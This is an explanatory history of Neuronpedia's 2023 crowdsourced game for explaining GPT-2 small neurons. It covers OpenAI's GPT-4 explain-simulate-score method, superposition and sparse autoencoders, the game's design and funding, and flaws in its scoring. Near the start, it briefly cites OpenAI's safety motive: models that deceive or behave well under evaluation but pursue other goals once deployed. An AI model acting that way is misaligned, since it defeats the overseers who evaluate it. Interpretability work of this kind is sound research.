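# Neuronpedia's first version: the 2023 game for explaining GPT-2 neurons

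## Explaining neurons before the game: OpenAI's method of May 2023

Neuronpedia is a website that researchers use to study the insides of AI models. The engineer Johnny Lin originally built it in the summer of 2023 as a game in which anyone could write and vote on short explanations of what single neurons in the language model GPT-2 respond to. Lin ended the game in early 2024.

Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, credits two earlier projects as starting material for the game. In one, OpenAI used GPT-4, then its strongest model, to explain GPT-2's neurons automatically. The other was Neuroscope, researcher Neel Nanda's catalogue of the texts that make each neuron respond most strongly. Both belong to interpretability, the field that tries to work out what happens inside neural networks.

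### Neurons and their top-activating texts

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 in several sizes, takes in text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next token. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which passes through a series of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Each part computes a result from the list and adds it back. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into probabilities for the next token.

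The neurons in this story sit in the MLPs. Each one computes a single number per token:

$$a = g(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's activation, $x$ is the residual stream at that token (after some rescaling), $w$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $g$ is a fixed function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. The model learned $w$ and $b$ in training. Attention has already mixed in information from earlier tokens, so the same word can produce a high activation in one sentence and none in another.

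Training sets a neuron's weights without anyone assigning it a role, so people have to find out afterwards what it responds to. They usually run a large amount of text through the model, record the neuron's activations, and look at the excerpts where it activates most strongly, called its top-activating texts. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the example of a neuron in GPT-2's fifth layer that responds to citations, with a reference to chapter and verse of the Testament of Moses as the sample text. A person who reads a handful of such excerpts can often guess the pattern and describe it in a phrase, which is called an explanation.

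OpenAI wanted an explanation for every neuron for safety reasons. It may be hard to tell from a model's outputs whether it relies on biased shortcuts or engages in deception, and looking inside might help. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* reported that the concern included models that behave well under evaluation and pursue other goals once deployed. But reading top-activating texts by hand is slow, and models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters have far too many neurons for people to explain this way.

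### Explain, simulate, score

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), published by OpenAI on May 9, 2023, introduced a method for using one language model to explain the neurons of another. Nick Cammarata had the idea of asking GPT-4 for explanations, and William Saunders devised the way of scoring them. The method used GPT-4 to study GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, in three steps.

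**Explain.** The team ran 60,000 random excerpts from the training data, each 64 tokens long, through GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023). They gave GPT-4 a few worked examples, followed by the neuron's excerpts as a list of tokens with the activation next to each, and GPT-4 wrote a short phrase such as "references to movies, characters, and entertainment". Using more than five excerpts hardly raised the scores, and including excerpts with weaker activations lowered them, according to the summary in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024).

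In the simulation step, a second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, received the explanation and a text without the neuron's real activations. It predicted the activation on every token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The prompt contained a few worked examples, followed by the text with each activation marked as unknown. At each position, the team averaged the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the simulator gave each one, which produced predictions for a whole text in one pass.

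**Score.** The explanation score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. With $s_i$ for the simulator's prediction on token $i$, $a_i$ for the real activation, and bars for averages over all tokens in the scoring texts:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(a_i - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations. A score near 0 means that the explanation didn't help predict them. Doubling every prediction would not change the score, because it depends only on the pattern.

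The team scored each neuron's explanation on ten excerpts that the explainer had not seen, five top-activating and five drawn at random, as Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) describe in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They mixed the two kinds because most neurons activate weakly, if at all, on most text. A purely random sample might therefore contain no strong activations, and the correlation would then measure little except noise. But because half of the test consists of texts where the neuron activates most strongly, the score mostly reflects how well an explanation covers those responses. Later audits found that even explanations with high scores could make many wrong predictions.

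The team did check the correlation against a more demanding test, which the course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, lay out. Run GPT-2 XL, but overwrite the neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions, and see how far the model's next-token probabilities move. Then do the same with the neuron stuck at its average activation. The ablation score compares the two:

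$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{sim}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{sim}}$ is the distance between the model's normal next-token probabilities and those from the run with simulated activations, and $D_{\text{mean}}$ is the same distance for the run with the average. Both distances are Jensen–Shannon divergences, which measure how far apart two sets of probabilities are, averaged over tokens and texts. The score is 1 if replacing the real neuron with the simulated one leaves the output unchanged, and 0 if the simulation does no better than the average. This score is a more direct measure of whether an explanation captures what the neuron does for the model, but it takes a lot of computation, so the team used correlation instead after finding that it tracked the ablation score reasonably well.

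GPT-4 both wrote and graded the explanations, so a phrase could in principle work as a code that scored well but meant nothing to a person. OpenAI's researchers had to rule this out too. Human raters preferred the higher-scoring explanations, which is some reassurance.

### What came out

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, 6,400 in each of its 48 layers, and OpenAI released an explanation and a score for every one. Over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8. By GPT-4's scoring, an explanation at that level covers most of a neuron's strongest responses. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 such explanations in the data. Both counts are well under one percent of the neurons.

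Most of the other explanations scored poorly. Pichat and colleagues give the average score as 0.15, and scores fell in the deeper layers. Lee and colleagues re-ran the original prompt on 480 randomly chosen neurons, with GPT-4 as explainer but the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct as simulator, and got an average of 0.12. Scores were even lower for larger subject models, although the method is meant for inspecting the largest ones.

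OpenAI itself conceded that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". A neuron that responds to one particular word is easy to explain, and a simple table of each token's average activation can predict it too. The neurons that such a table could not predict were more rewarding, and Dan Mossing, one of the paper's authors, went looking for them that way. The team's finds included:

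- a neuron for "had", but only in talk of how things might have gone differently
- a neuron for "together", but only after "get"
- a neuron that responds when a sequence breaks its own pattern, as in 1, 2, 3, 5
- neurons that respond where a certain word, such as "from", is likely to come next

A phrase can describe all of these, but GPT-4 often wrote phrases that were too broad. OpenAI also reported finding many interesting neurons that GPT-4 could not explain at all.

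The result most relevant to what Lin built later is that OpenAI's paid contractors wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. Pichat and colleagues nevertheless describe the scores of both as low. A better explainer could therefore have raised the scores somewhat, but the explainer cannot have been the whole problem. The simulator may have been part of it, since it was still worse than a human at predicting activations from an explanation. The neurons were probably part of it too, because some may have no short, accurate description.

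The team tried to separate these causes with 19 "neuron puzzles". These were invented activation patterns whose correct explanations the team chose in advance, since the correct explanation of a real neuron is not known.

Several changes raised the scores. GPT-4 could propose possible counterexamples to its own explanation and revise it based on the neuron's actual responses. More capable explainers did better on average, though the gain was slow. Training the subject model with a different activation function (the curve $g$ above) also helped, but this doesn't help explain a model that has already been trained.

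### The limits OpenAI named

OpenAI acknowledged that the method only related a neuron's activation to the text. It did not explain how the model computed the activation or what the rest of the model did with it. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on periods. The neuron might be signaling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences, and the explanation would be the same in both cases. An explanation describes a correlation in the texts examined, so it could fail badly on other kinds of text.

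The method was also expensive. EleutherAI, a research group that later built a cheaper pipeline, estimated that explaining 1.5 million units of GPT-2 would cost roughly $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own pipeline and an open model.

The objection that most shaped later work was that a short phrase may be the wrong form for an explanation. Some neurons might represent concepts that people have no word for. Others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a unit that activates on mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles. If the five top-activating texts are all about Socrates, the explanation will leave out Los Angeles. If they are mixed, the explainer has to join the two with an awkward "or" or write something vague enough to cover both.

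The leading explanation for this is superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons or numbers in its residual stream, so it spreads each concept over many of them, and the concepts overlap. On this view, a single neuron is a poor unit to explain because it represents parts of many concepts. A better candidate is a direction, also called a feature, which is a weighted combination of neurons (or of the numbers in the residual stream) treated as a single unit with its own activation on each token.

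Bills and colleagues tested this idea in a small experiment by Leo Gao. Gao started from a random direction and had GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations. With the simulated activations held fixed, Gao then adjusted the direction's weights so that its real activations correlated better with them, and repeated the process. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the resulting directions in layer 10 had an average score of 0.718, while the layer's neurons averaged 0.147. The comparison somewhat favors the directions, because the procedure adjusts each one to fit its explanation. The experiment shows that the model has directions that a short phrase describes well, but not that the model uses them.

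A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without any explanations to aim at. It is a small, separate network that takes in a model's activations at some point, a list $\phi(x)$, and learns to rebuild them from a much longer menu of directions. Zhang and Wang write the standard form as

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(W(\phi(x) - b_d) + b_e)_i, \qquad \hat{\phi}(x) = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

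The first equation gives the activation $f_i$ of each direction, where ReLU turns negative values into zero. The second multiplies each direction $d_i$ by its activation and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{\phi}$. $W$, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned weights and constants. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction but keeps the number of directions active on each token low. For GPT-2 small, whose residual stream is 768 numbers wide, public SAEs have 32,768 or 131,072 directions. Researchers hope that each direction will stand for one concept, and so be easier to explain than a neuron.

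### Neuroscope and GPT-2 small

Neel Nanda's Neuroscope, from 2022, is a set of web pages, one per neuron. Each page shows the 20 texts on which that neuron's activation peaked, with every token colored by activation, but no explanation of the neuron. *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023), which presents a tool built on top of Neuroscope, reports that Neuroscope covers 25 models, four of them versions of GPT-2, and uses texts 1,024 tokens long, sixteen times the length of OpenAI's excerpts. Nanda sampled the texts from data similar to each model's training data. When he used OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, he searched 9 billion tokens.

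Neuroscope covers so much text that it can find rare triggers that a sample of 60,000 short excerpts would miss. But it collects only the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, and Garde and colleagues caution that a neuron's behavior on those texts may not be typical of its behavior in general. An explanation based only on those texts can fit them perfectly and still be wrong about all the weaker activations.

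Both projects covered GPT-2 small, the model that Lin chose. It has 124 million parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in GPT-2 XL, and 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total. OpenAI's headline figures are for the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, which players did not see, but OpenAI had also released GPT-4's explanations and scores for the small model.

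## July 2023: the first public version and its reception

Johnny Lin announced Neuronpedia on July 26, 2023, on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers and interested amateurs discuss their work. OpenAI had published its method for explaining neurons eleven weeks earlier, and Lin had been building the site for three weeks. Lin called it an experimental beta and asked readers not to share it yet on bigger forums such as Reddit.

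### From a reference site to a game

Lin came to interpretability from app development. In a biography on Manifund, a website where projects apply publicly for grants, Lin mentions engineering work at Apple and several apps, the most popular of which had over a million downloads. After leaving a startup, Lin asked for advice from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people choose careers that address major global problems. It introduced Lin to William Saunders, who had devised the scoring in OpenAI's paper. Saunders gave Lin informal advice on what products might help safety researchers, but not on behalf of any company.

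The first prototypes were a reference site where visitors could browse random neurons, and Lin later built the game on top of it. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) gives a research reason for adding the game: explanations written by people and scored by a language model could serve as training data for models that explain neurons accurately.

In the announcement, Lin said the site was meant to increase understanding of AI, so that people can build safer systems, and to increase public engagement with AI safety. Lin wanted it to become a Wikipedia for neurons that people would write by playing a game, and designed it so that players needed no technical knowledge.

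Lin hoped that millions of people would eventually play every day, as they do Wordle or the New York Times crossword, with regular contests and leaderboards by country and region. Lin expected the game to interest thousands of them in AI safety, and some to change careers or start doing research. AI companies would post new versions of their models as "campaigns" for players to work through, and would use what they learned to make later versions safer. The first campaign covered only the 3,072 neurons in layer 6 of GPT-2 small.

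### How a round worked

Lin described the game as word association. Each round showed one neuron (the "puzzle") and the texts that activated it most strongly (the "clues"). The player had to work out what the clues had in common. Below the clues, the screen had room for three existing explanations, which could come from GPT-4 or other players.

A player who thought an existing explanation fit could vote for it by clicking, and the game moved on to the next neuron. A player with a better idea could type a new explanation. The site then scored it with OpenAI's simulator and showed whether it had beaten the highest score so far. A player with no idea could skip the neuron.

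Skipping earned a point, just as voting did. One player complained that this made the points meaningless. Lin had hesitated over the rule, but worried that if only votes earned points, players would vote for explanations they didn't believe. The drawback was that a skip didn't record whether the player was bored, was stumped, or had concluded that the neuron had no single pattern. Another player asked for a way to say that no existing explanation fit, and Lin agreed that this would be useful information.

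Players could vote for an explanation but not against one. Lin had made this choice on instinct and said its pros and cons needed more research. Several people voted by accident because they hadn't realized that clicking an explanation counted as a vote. Lin soon added a warning before a player's first vote.

An "advanced mode" showed each explanation's author and score. It also let players test how strongly the neuron activated on their own text. This was the game's best way to catch misleading clues, because a player who suspected that a neuron responded to colors could try a sentence with a color in it. But the site did not re-score existing explanations using a player's text if it activated the neuron more strongly than the known ones. Lin wanted to add this, given more resources, to make the scores more accurate.

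### What the scores cost

Scoring each explanation cost about $0.24, which Lin paid out of personal savings along with the hosting bills. Lin therefore limited each player to three new explanations a day, and raised the limit to ten soon after the announcement. Some players reached the limit just as they were getting interested.

At that price, scoring one new explanation per neuron would cost about $737 for layer 6 and about $8,850 for all 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small. Both figures assume only one explanation per neuron, which is a low estimate for a game in which players are supposed to improve on each other's attempts.

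The cost of scoring explanations was manageable for one small model, but it would have been far more with the hoped-for millions of daily players. A player who used all ten explanations cost Lin $2.40 a day, so a million people submitting one explanation each would have cost $240,000 a day. Votes needed no scoring, so a mass audience would have had to spend most of its time voting, or Lin would have needed a much cheaper way to score explanations.

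One player proposed that the site accept explanations without a score and run the simulator only on those that attracted enough votes. Lin liked the idea, but the site was so new that most explanations had few or no votes, so there was no sensible threshold yet. Another player said they would happily continue past the limit without an automatic score.

### Ten ways to fail

Lin's announcement included a list of reasons why the project might not reach its objectives:

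1. Too few people care about AI safety or think it is a real problem.
2. Neurons are the wrong unit for useful interpretability, and Neuronpedia can't adapt to the right one.
3. Even the best human explanations are not good.
4. The scoring algorithm is bad, and nobody can improve it.
5. The game isn't engaging enough.
6. Bugs.
7. Money runs out.
8. AI companies shut the site down with copyright claims or legal threats.
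9. Abusive users or spam get out of control.
10. The whole effort is too slow to stop misaligned AI.

Lin thought all of these problems could be overcome. An engineer with enough time can fix bugs and keep out spam, but whether the second, third and fourth problems can be solved depends on facts about language models that nobody had established in July 2023. For example, if a neuron has no short, accurate description, players can't find one however well the game is designed.

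### First impressions

The LessWrong post drew about fifty comments, counting Lin's replies, and most commenters liked the site. Neel Nanda, whose Neuroscope data it used, called it lovely looking, especially for three weeks' work. One player found the game addictive. Another compared it to Foldit, an online game whose players work on how proteins fold, and hoped it would have similar success.

The practical complaints mattered mostly because Lin was aiming at the general public. At first, players could log in only with an account on GitHub, a site for programmers. One reader solved the first puzzle, reached the login page and left. Another pointed out that most non-technical people have no GitHub account. A third was annoyed that they had to log in after answering and that their answer was then lost. The server also ran out of memory and crashed, so Lin replaced it with one that had eight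 times as much. Lin also fixed the sign-in problem and planned to add Google, Apple and email logins before a wider release.

A player who came across what looked like erotica among the clues asked for a filter. About half of the clue texts were web pages scraped for OpenWebText. Lin first considered skipping any neuron with explicit clues, but nearly every neuron had some text that a list of bad words would flag. The eventual filter hid individual texts rather than whole neurons. Lin kept it off by default because players who saw more of the clues could write more accurate explanations.

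### Were neurons the wrong unit?

The most common criticism was the second item on Lin's own list. Nanda called it the core problem, since superposition leaves many neurons polysemantic. He thought it "pretty insurmountable", though not fatal to the website, and suggested a button for marking a neuron as a polysemantic mess.

Lin agreed that the game had to deal with this before it reached a wider audience. Besides Nanda's button, Lin considered warning players, letting them vote for several explanations in one round, and encouraging explanations with "or", such as "cat or tomato or purple". Another player had proposed a special symbol to separate a neuron's meanings. Lin thought a plain "or" would work, since the simulator should be able to use both halves of the phrase.

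Lin came to see problems with both ways of recording a neuron's multiple meanings. A single explanation covering four or five meanings would be long, and players could resubmit it with the parts in a different order. Separate explanations would avoid this, but players would then have to rank them or choose several instead of casting one vote. Neither method would help with a neuron whose activations follow no pattern that a person can name.

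A commenter named Adam, who was building a similar tool, had a different objection. The first neuron Adam saw came with GPT-4's explanation "words related to expressing personal emotions or feelings", which didn't fit the clues at all, but Adam couldn't think of a good replacement. Another player looked at the same neuron and tentatively guessed that it responded to tokens on or after articles and possessives.

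Adam's larger point was that the clues show when a neuron activates, but not what it reads from the residual stream or what it writes back. Two neurons could activate on similar tokens and play completely different roles. OpenAI had made a similar point with its neuron that activates on periods. Adam also suspected that many neurons would be almost hopeless to interpret without knowing what the residual stream contained. He was building a tool, Residual Viewer, that would let users explain directions in the residual stream, and Lin got in touch to discuss it.

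Two more researchers argued for directions. Hoagy Cunningham called them the best current guess for the right unit. Cunningham and colleagues had used dictionary learning, the approach behind sparse autoencoders, to find directions that were easier to interpret than neurons, although these did not capture everything in the model's activations. Cunningham offered to supply a set of these directions for layer 6 of GPT-2 small. That would have been a good test, since the same players could have tried to explain both neurons and directions from the same layer.

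Logan Riggs had found one direction that responded to German text and another that responded to words in title case. Riggs advised Lin to wait until researchers had more established sets of directions, but also suggested showing which earlier tokens cause an activation, which would help with neurons too. Riggs identified these tokens by removing tokens one at a time and measuring how much the activation changed. Without this information, a player might see a unit activate on dozens of unrelated words and miss that each follows "the".

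Lin called moving beyond neurons a high priority and opened a channel for it on the project's Discord chat server. Within a few months the game also included directions, and in early 2024 they became the site's main focus.

Some players found many of the neurons understandable. A player called duck_master thought that many responded to very specific keywords or turns of phrase, while the automatic explanations tended to describe vague topics or sentiments. duck_master guessed that many neurons were "effectively regexes". A regex, or regular expression, is a simple pattern that a computer uses to search text, such as "any word that ends in -ing". The player who had tried to explain Adam's neuron had a similar impression, finding most neurons fairly easy to interpret plausibly. That player thought they responded to low-level things such as conjunctions or the second token of a word, and that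 some seemed to combine two unrelated patterns.

If duck_master was right, people could improve on GPT-4's explanations by spotting the exact keyword and replacing a vague phrase with a precise one. The precise phrases might not help much with safety, though, since a catalog of conjunction detectors is of little use for judging whether a model is deceptive. Both players were also judging mainly from the strongest activations, and their impressions may not hold for the weaker ones.

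### Showing players the other answers

Two players worried about confirmation bias. The game showed existing explanations while the player was still reading the clues, so a wrong but plausible one could influence how the player interpreted the clues. One of them, Martin, had been avoiding the explanations until forming their own opinion, and proposed that the game hide them until the player clicked.

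Lin acknowledged some risk of bias but let players see the existing answers because they would otherwise resubmit them in slightly different words. The site rejected only exact duplicates, so "banana" and "bananas" would both get through. That would clutter the screen and could split the vote. If three players voted for "banana", three for "bananas" and four for "cherry", "cherry" would win even though six of the ten players preferred the other answer.

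Lin thought better software could solve this. The site could hide existing explanations, compare each new one with them, perhaps using GPT-4, and count a near-duplicate as a vote for the explanation it matched. It was hard to decide how similar two explanations had to be to count as duplicates, because phrases that look almost the same to a person can get very different scores from the simulator.

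Martin's version would have produced better evidence, at least for the votes. It is a good sign that the pattern is there when several people arrive at the same explanation independently, but clicking on a phrase they were shown means only that they found it acceptable. The bias matters less for the automatic scores, because the simulator has no information about what the player saw. Seeing existing explanations could still make players less likely to come up with something new.

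### The first grants

Lin had no revenue or backers at launch. Manifund gives people called regrantors budgets to spend on projects they believe in, and Austin Chen of Manifund gave Lin $2,500 from such a budget. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) dates the grant to July 2023 and confirms that it was Neuronpedia's first funding.

Chen made the grant retroactive, paying Lin for work already done. Chen felt confident judging web apps and found this one polished, with a good interface for a complicated idea. Chen also liked that Lin had built a working demo before asking for money, and wanted more people with Lin's record of releasing useful apps to work on AI safety. Chen estimated that three to four weeks of engineering at this quality would normally cost $10,000 to $20,000. The $2,500 would have paid for about 10,400 scorings, or roughly three for each neuron in layer 6, if Lin had spent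 it all on scoring.

Chen was much less sure about the game itself. Chen thought it might not be fun enough to spread on its own, and was even less sure whether it would help technical safety research. So the grant was mostly a bet on Lin. Manifund now counts it among its most successful early grants, but bases that on the research tool Neuronpedia later became.

A larger grant of $25,000 followed, but its source is less clear. Joel Becker, another Manifund regrantor, congratulated Lin on a grant "from EV" and asked how it changed the request for funding. Lin replied that the request would go down by $25,000. "EV" almost certainly means Effective Ventures, an organization that provided a legal home for several projects in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Lin later mentioned a three-month grant from "an EA fund", which is consistent with this reading.

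One candidate is the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports a lot of AI safety work and had Effective Ventures as its fiscal sponsor. *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) lists the fund's grants from May 2023 onwards, but none of the 2023 entries names Lin or is for $25,000. That doesn't rule the fund out, because 13 grantees asked it not to report their grants publicly.

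The most direct challenge to the project's purpose also came on Manifund, from Anton Makiievskyi, a former poker player who was volunteering for Manifund and donating to its projects. Makiievskyi enjoyed the game and joked about buying a subscription, but couldn't see how naming neurons would help with AI safety. Makiievskyi also asked whether the network could generate the explanations itself and, if not, how the site scored what players wrote.

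Lin, who said he had no expertise in interpretability, answered that lessons from small models could ideally carry over to larger ones. If researchers found a neuron or group of neurons connected with violent actions, they might be able to change the model to reduce its effect, though this could damage something else. It might also be useful to record how people arrive at good explanations, such as which activations they look at and which neurons they find easy.

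GPT-4 had already written explanations for these neurons, but Lin wanted to ask people because he thought GPT-4's explanations weren't very good. OpenAI's contractors had done better than GPT-4, but people could lose that advantage as models improved. Lin's plan to train explainer models on the players' work would have made them lose it sooner. Players would then have been most useful early on, and only if they could beat GPT-4 often enough to give a new model something to learn from.

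## The role-playing game, its data and what the scores measured

Lin announced version 1.0 on the Effective Altruism Forum in the fall of 2023 and said it was ready for the general public. The announcement most likely came in October, since a three-month grant that followed the July launch had only a few weeks left. Lin posted the game instead of the final report the funder had asked for.

The word-association screen had become a role-playing game with pixel art. Players had a character that gained levels and used equipment and potions. They could play on a phone and log in with email, Apple or Google, so they no longer needed a GitHub account.

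Explain Mode kept the original task of reading a neuron's top-activating texts and writing an explanation, though some puzzles now used directions from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. In Dig Mode, players checked whether explanations were accurate and earned "Bones", a currency they could spend in the in-game shop on items such as colorful hats for their character and its pet. A leaderboard ranked the players.

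The game got a little attention beyond the AI safety forums. *Open Thread 305*, a weekly post on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, linked to a comment by Lin as an "attempt to gamify explaining AI".

### A puzzle without a known answer

Lin found it hard to make the game both fun and useful. The designer of an ordinary game can change anything to keep people playing, for example by generating thousands of easy puzzles that make them feel good, but Lin had to use the neurons in GPT-2 small. Wordle has a definite solution each day, so winning feels satisfying and fair. A player explaining a neuron, which has no known right answer, could write a good explanation and still get a score that seemed unfair.

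Lin was optimistic that clever gameplay changes could solve this, and pointed out that some very involved players were happy to help even if the game wasn't as engaging as Zelda or Mario. He also wanted to start newcomers on a few made-up puzzles, because the jump from the tutorial to real neurons was too abrupt. Made-up puzzles have known answers, so they could also have measured how good the players were, much as OpenAI's 19 neuron puzzles did for GPT-4.

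Because the correct answers were not known, the game used the explanation score as a proxy for correctness. The score determined whether players had won, and the claim that they did better than GPT-4 is also based on it.

### How much the players produced

Lin published totals with version 1.0, in an early-2024 progress update on Manifund, and in a March 2025 retrospective.

| When | Explanations | Share scoring above GPT-4's | Votes | Checks |
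|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, fall 2023 | over 3,000, from players | over half | over 500 | over 2,000 explanations verified |
| Update, early 2024 | about 20,000 | not given | not given | about 10,000 "digs" |
| Retrospective, March 2025 | over 10,000, from users | half | not given | not given |

The last two totals differ by a factor of about two and may count different things. In the retrospective, Lin specified user-submitted explanations, but in the update he didn't say who wrote the explanations, so they could include some by language models. The checks are also hard to compare, because several digs could be about the same explanation.

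The number of votes is surprisingly low. Lin had designed the July version so that voting would be easy and players would write explanations only occasionally, yet they wrote about six explanations for every vote. The 500 votes could cover at most 500 of the 3,000 explanations, so the great majority had none, and votes could do little to correct a bad automatic score. Scoring all 3,000 explanations at the July price of $0.24 each would have cost about $720, which was affordable for a beta.

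### Did players beat GPT-4?

People could plausibly improve on GPT-4's explanations, since OpenAI's paid contractors had done so. But the "half" in Lin's totals didn't come from a controlled comparison, and several features of the game probably favored the players.

The most important caveat is probably that players could choose their neurons. They could skip any puzzle that stumped them, and had little reason to write anything where GPT-4's explanation already looked right. The neurons they explained were therefore probably ones where GPT-4 had done worse than usual. GPT-4's scores may often have been easy to beat, since its explanations for GPT-2 XL averaged only about 0.15. Lin's totals also leave out the margin, so 0.16 against 0.15 would count as a win.

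Players could also read GPT-4's explanation before writing their own. A player who narrows "words related to animals" to "cat" has improved the explanation, but the comparison is then between GPT-4 and a person who had GPT-4's help.

Players could also retry, and because the site showed their score each time, they could learn which wording scored well with the simulator. Retrying alone would not have raised the share of wins if Lin counted every attempt, since a player who lost twice and then won would have added two losses and one win to the total. In a comment on Neuronpedia, one player said their first response had been slightly better, but they "had to resubmit" because it didn't show as beating GPT.

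The choice of test texts may also have affected the scores. Lin said on Manifund that the site ran the simulator on the top known activating text. OpenAI had scored GPT-4's explanations on excerpts that GPT-4 had not seen, half of them random. If Neuronpedia scored players on the same texts they had just read as clues, players could write a phrase to fit those texts.

A fair comparison would have given players random neurons, hidden GPT-4's answers, allowed one attempt each, and scored both sides on new texts. Lin's totals support only the more modest claim that players often found wording that scored higher with the simulator than GPT-4's did, on neurons the players had chosen.

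OpenAI may also have prompted GPT-4 badly, which would have made it easier to beat. The prompt listed tokens with their activations, a format that is hard to read and takes about four times as many tokens as the text itself. Lee and colleagues tried four simpler formats. The best, called Summary, showed the plain text followed by a list of the tokens with high activations. With the weaker GPT-3.5 as explainer, this raised the average score on random GPT-2 XL neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 the scores were 0.121 and 0.124, not a significant difference. Summary prompts were less than half as long, which saved money, but they did little to improve GPT-4's explanations, at least by this measure.

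People soon lost whatever lead they had over language models at explaining neurons. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (October 2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much larger model than GPT-2 small. They trained a language model to write the descriptions, which were about as good as a human expert's on automated metrics.

### What players thought of the scores

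The players' comments include several complaints about the scoring. "The correct answer got a very low ranking", one wrote. Another described the top explanation for a neuron as "GPT's incorrect answer, which scores more points". A third apologized for submitting many versions of one answer, explaining that they were trying different phrasings because GPT's explanation kept the best score despite clearly missing something important. Some players objected even to scores that favored them, including one who thought another player's explanation was better than their own top-scoring one.

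People are more likely to comment when something annoys them, and a player who calls an answer correct may be mistaken, so we can't use these comments to estimate how often the scores were wrong. But the complaints are consistent with each other. One player, for instance, thought their own explanation was more specific, while the top one was "accurate by overgeneralizing".

Some comments also show good reasoning about what a unit responded to. A player guessed that one unit responded to "the" and "of" in titles. Someone tested this with a sentence about two characters from the game Diablo, "Itherael the Archangel of Fate" and "Deckard Cain the Elder", and the unit activated on "the" in both names. But the guess didn't explain strong activations on "Zeus" and "Majora's Mask", which contain neither word. Someone suggested that the unit might be predicting a phrase to come, such as "the God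 of Lightning" after "Zeus". The explanation score could reward this kind of reasoning only through the final wording of the explanation.

Other players got stuck. In many comments they called a neuron polysemantic or a mess, and one player asked what "shalt thou" and "comes" could have in common.

### Lin's cat problem

Lin listed scoring among the game's most significant flaws, because the simulator often failed to account for a token's context. If a neuron's strongest activations were all on "cat" in the phrases "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", the best explanation would seem to be "cat with a color before it", but "the word 'cat'" would often score higher.

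An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The neuron's real activations on the three tokens of "the blue cat" are 0, 0 and 10. Given the explanation "the word cat", the simulator predicts 0, 0 and 10, a perfect match. Given "cat after a color", it predicts 0, 5 and 10, because the explanation mentions color and "blue" is a color.

For the second explanation, the predictions differ from their average by −5, 0 and 5, and the real activations differ from theirs by about −3.33, −3.33 and 6.67. The explanation score is therefore

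$$\rho = \frac{(-5)(-3.33) + (0)(-3.33) + (5)(6.67)}{\sqrt{50}\,\sqrt{66.7}} \approx 0.87$$

The more accurate explanation loses, 0.87 to 1.00. Now add the text "the old cat", on which the neuron is silent because "old" is not a color:

| | "the blue cat" | "the old cat" | Score on first text | Score on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 0, 0, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | | |
| "the word cat" | 0, 0, 10 | 0, 0, 10 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
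| "cat after a color" | 0, 5, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The order flips. "The word cat" now wrongly predicts a 10 and drops to 0.63, while the other explanation gets the new text right.

The problem comes from both the simulator's poor handling of "blue" and the choice of test texts. If every test text comes from the neuron's strongest activations, every "cat" in the test may have a color before it, and then adding "after a color" to the explanation can only lower its score. Random excerpts help a little, but very few of them will contain a cat. A player could have typed "the old cat" into the site's activation tester and seen that the neuron didn't activate, but this would not have changed any scores. Even the re-scoring that Lin hoped to add was only for texts that activated the neuron strongly.

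Lin proposed three fixes:

- **A dedicated scoring model.** Lin was already working on training one, and thought the game had collected enough explanations and activations to do it. But training needs examples of good scores, and the existing scores had the very flaw that the new model was supposed to remove.
- **Scoring by players.** Dig Mode already collected people's judgments, but Lin hadn't had time to connect it to Explain Mode. It would also have been slow, because a player would have to wait for others to dig before seeing a score.
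- **Scoring without AI.** The player duck_master suggested regexes, the text-search patterns to which duck_master had compared many neurons. A computer can check "a color word followed by cat" exactly and almost for free. This would suit neurons that respond to fixed wording, but not one that responds to a theme such as sports. Lin hadn't worked out the details.

With any of these, the test would still have needed texts like "the old cat".

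### High scores and wrong predictions

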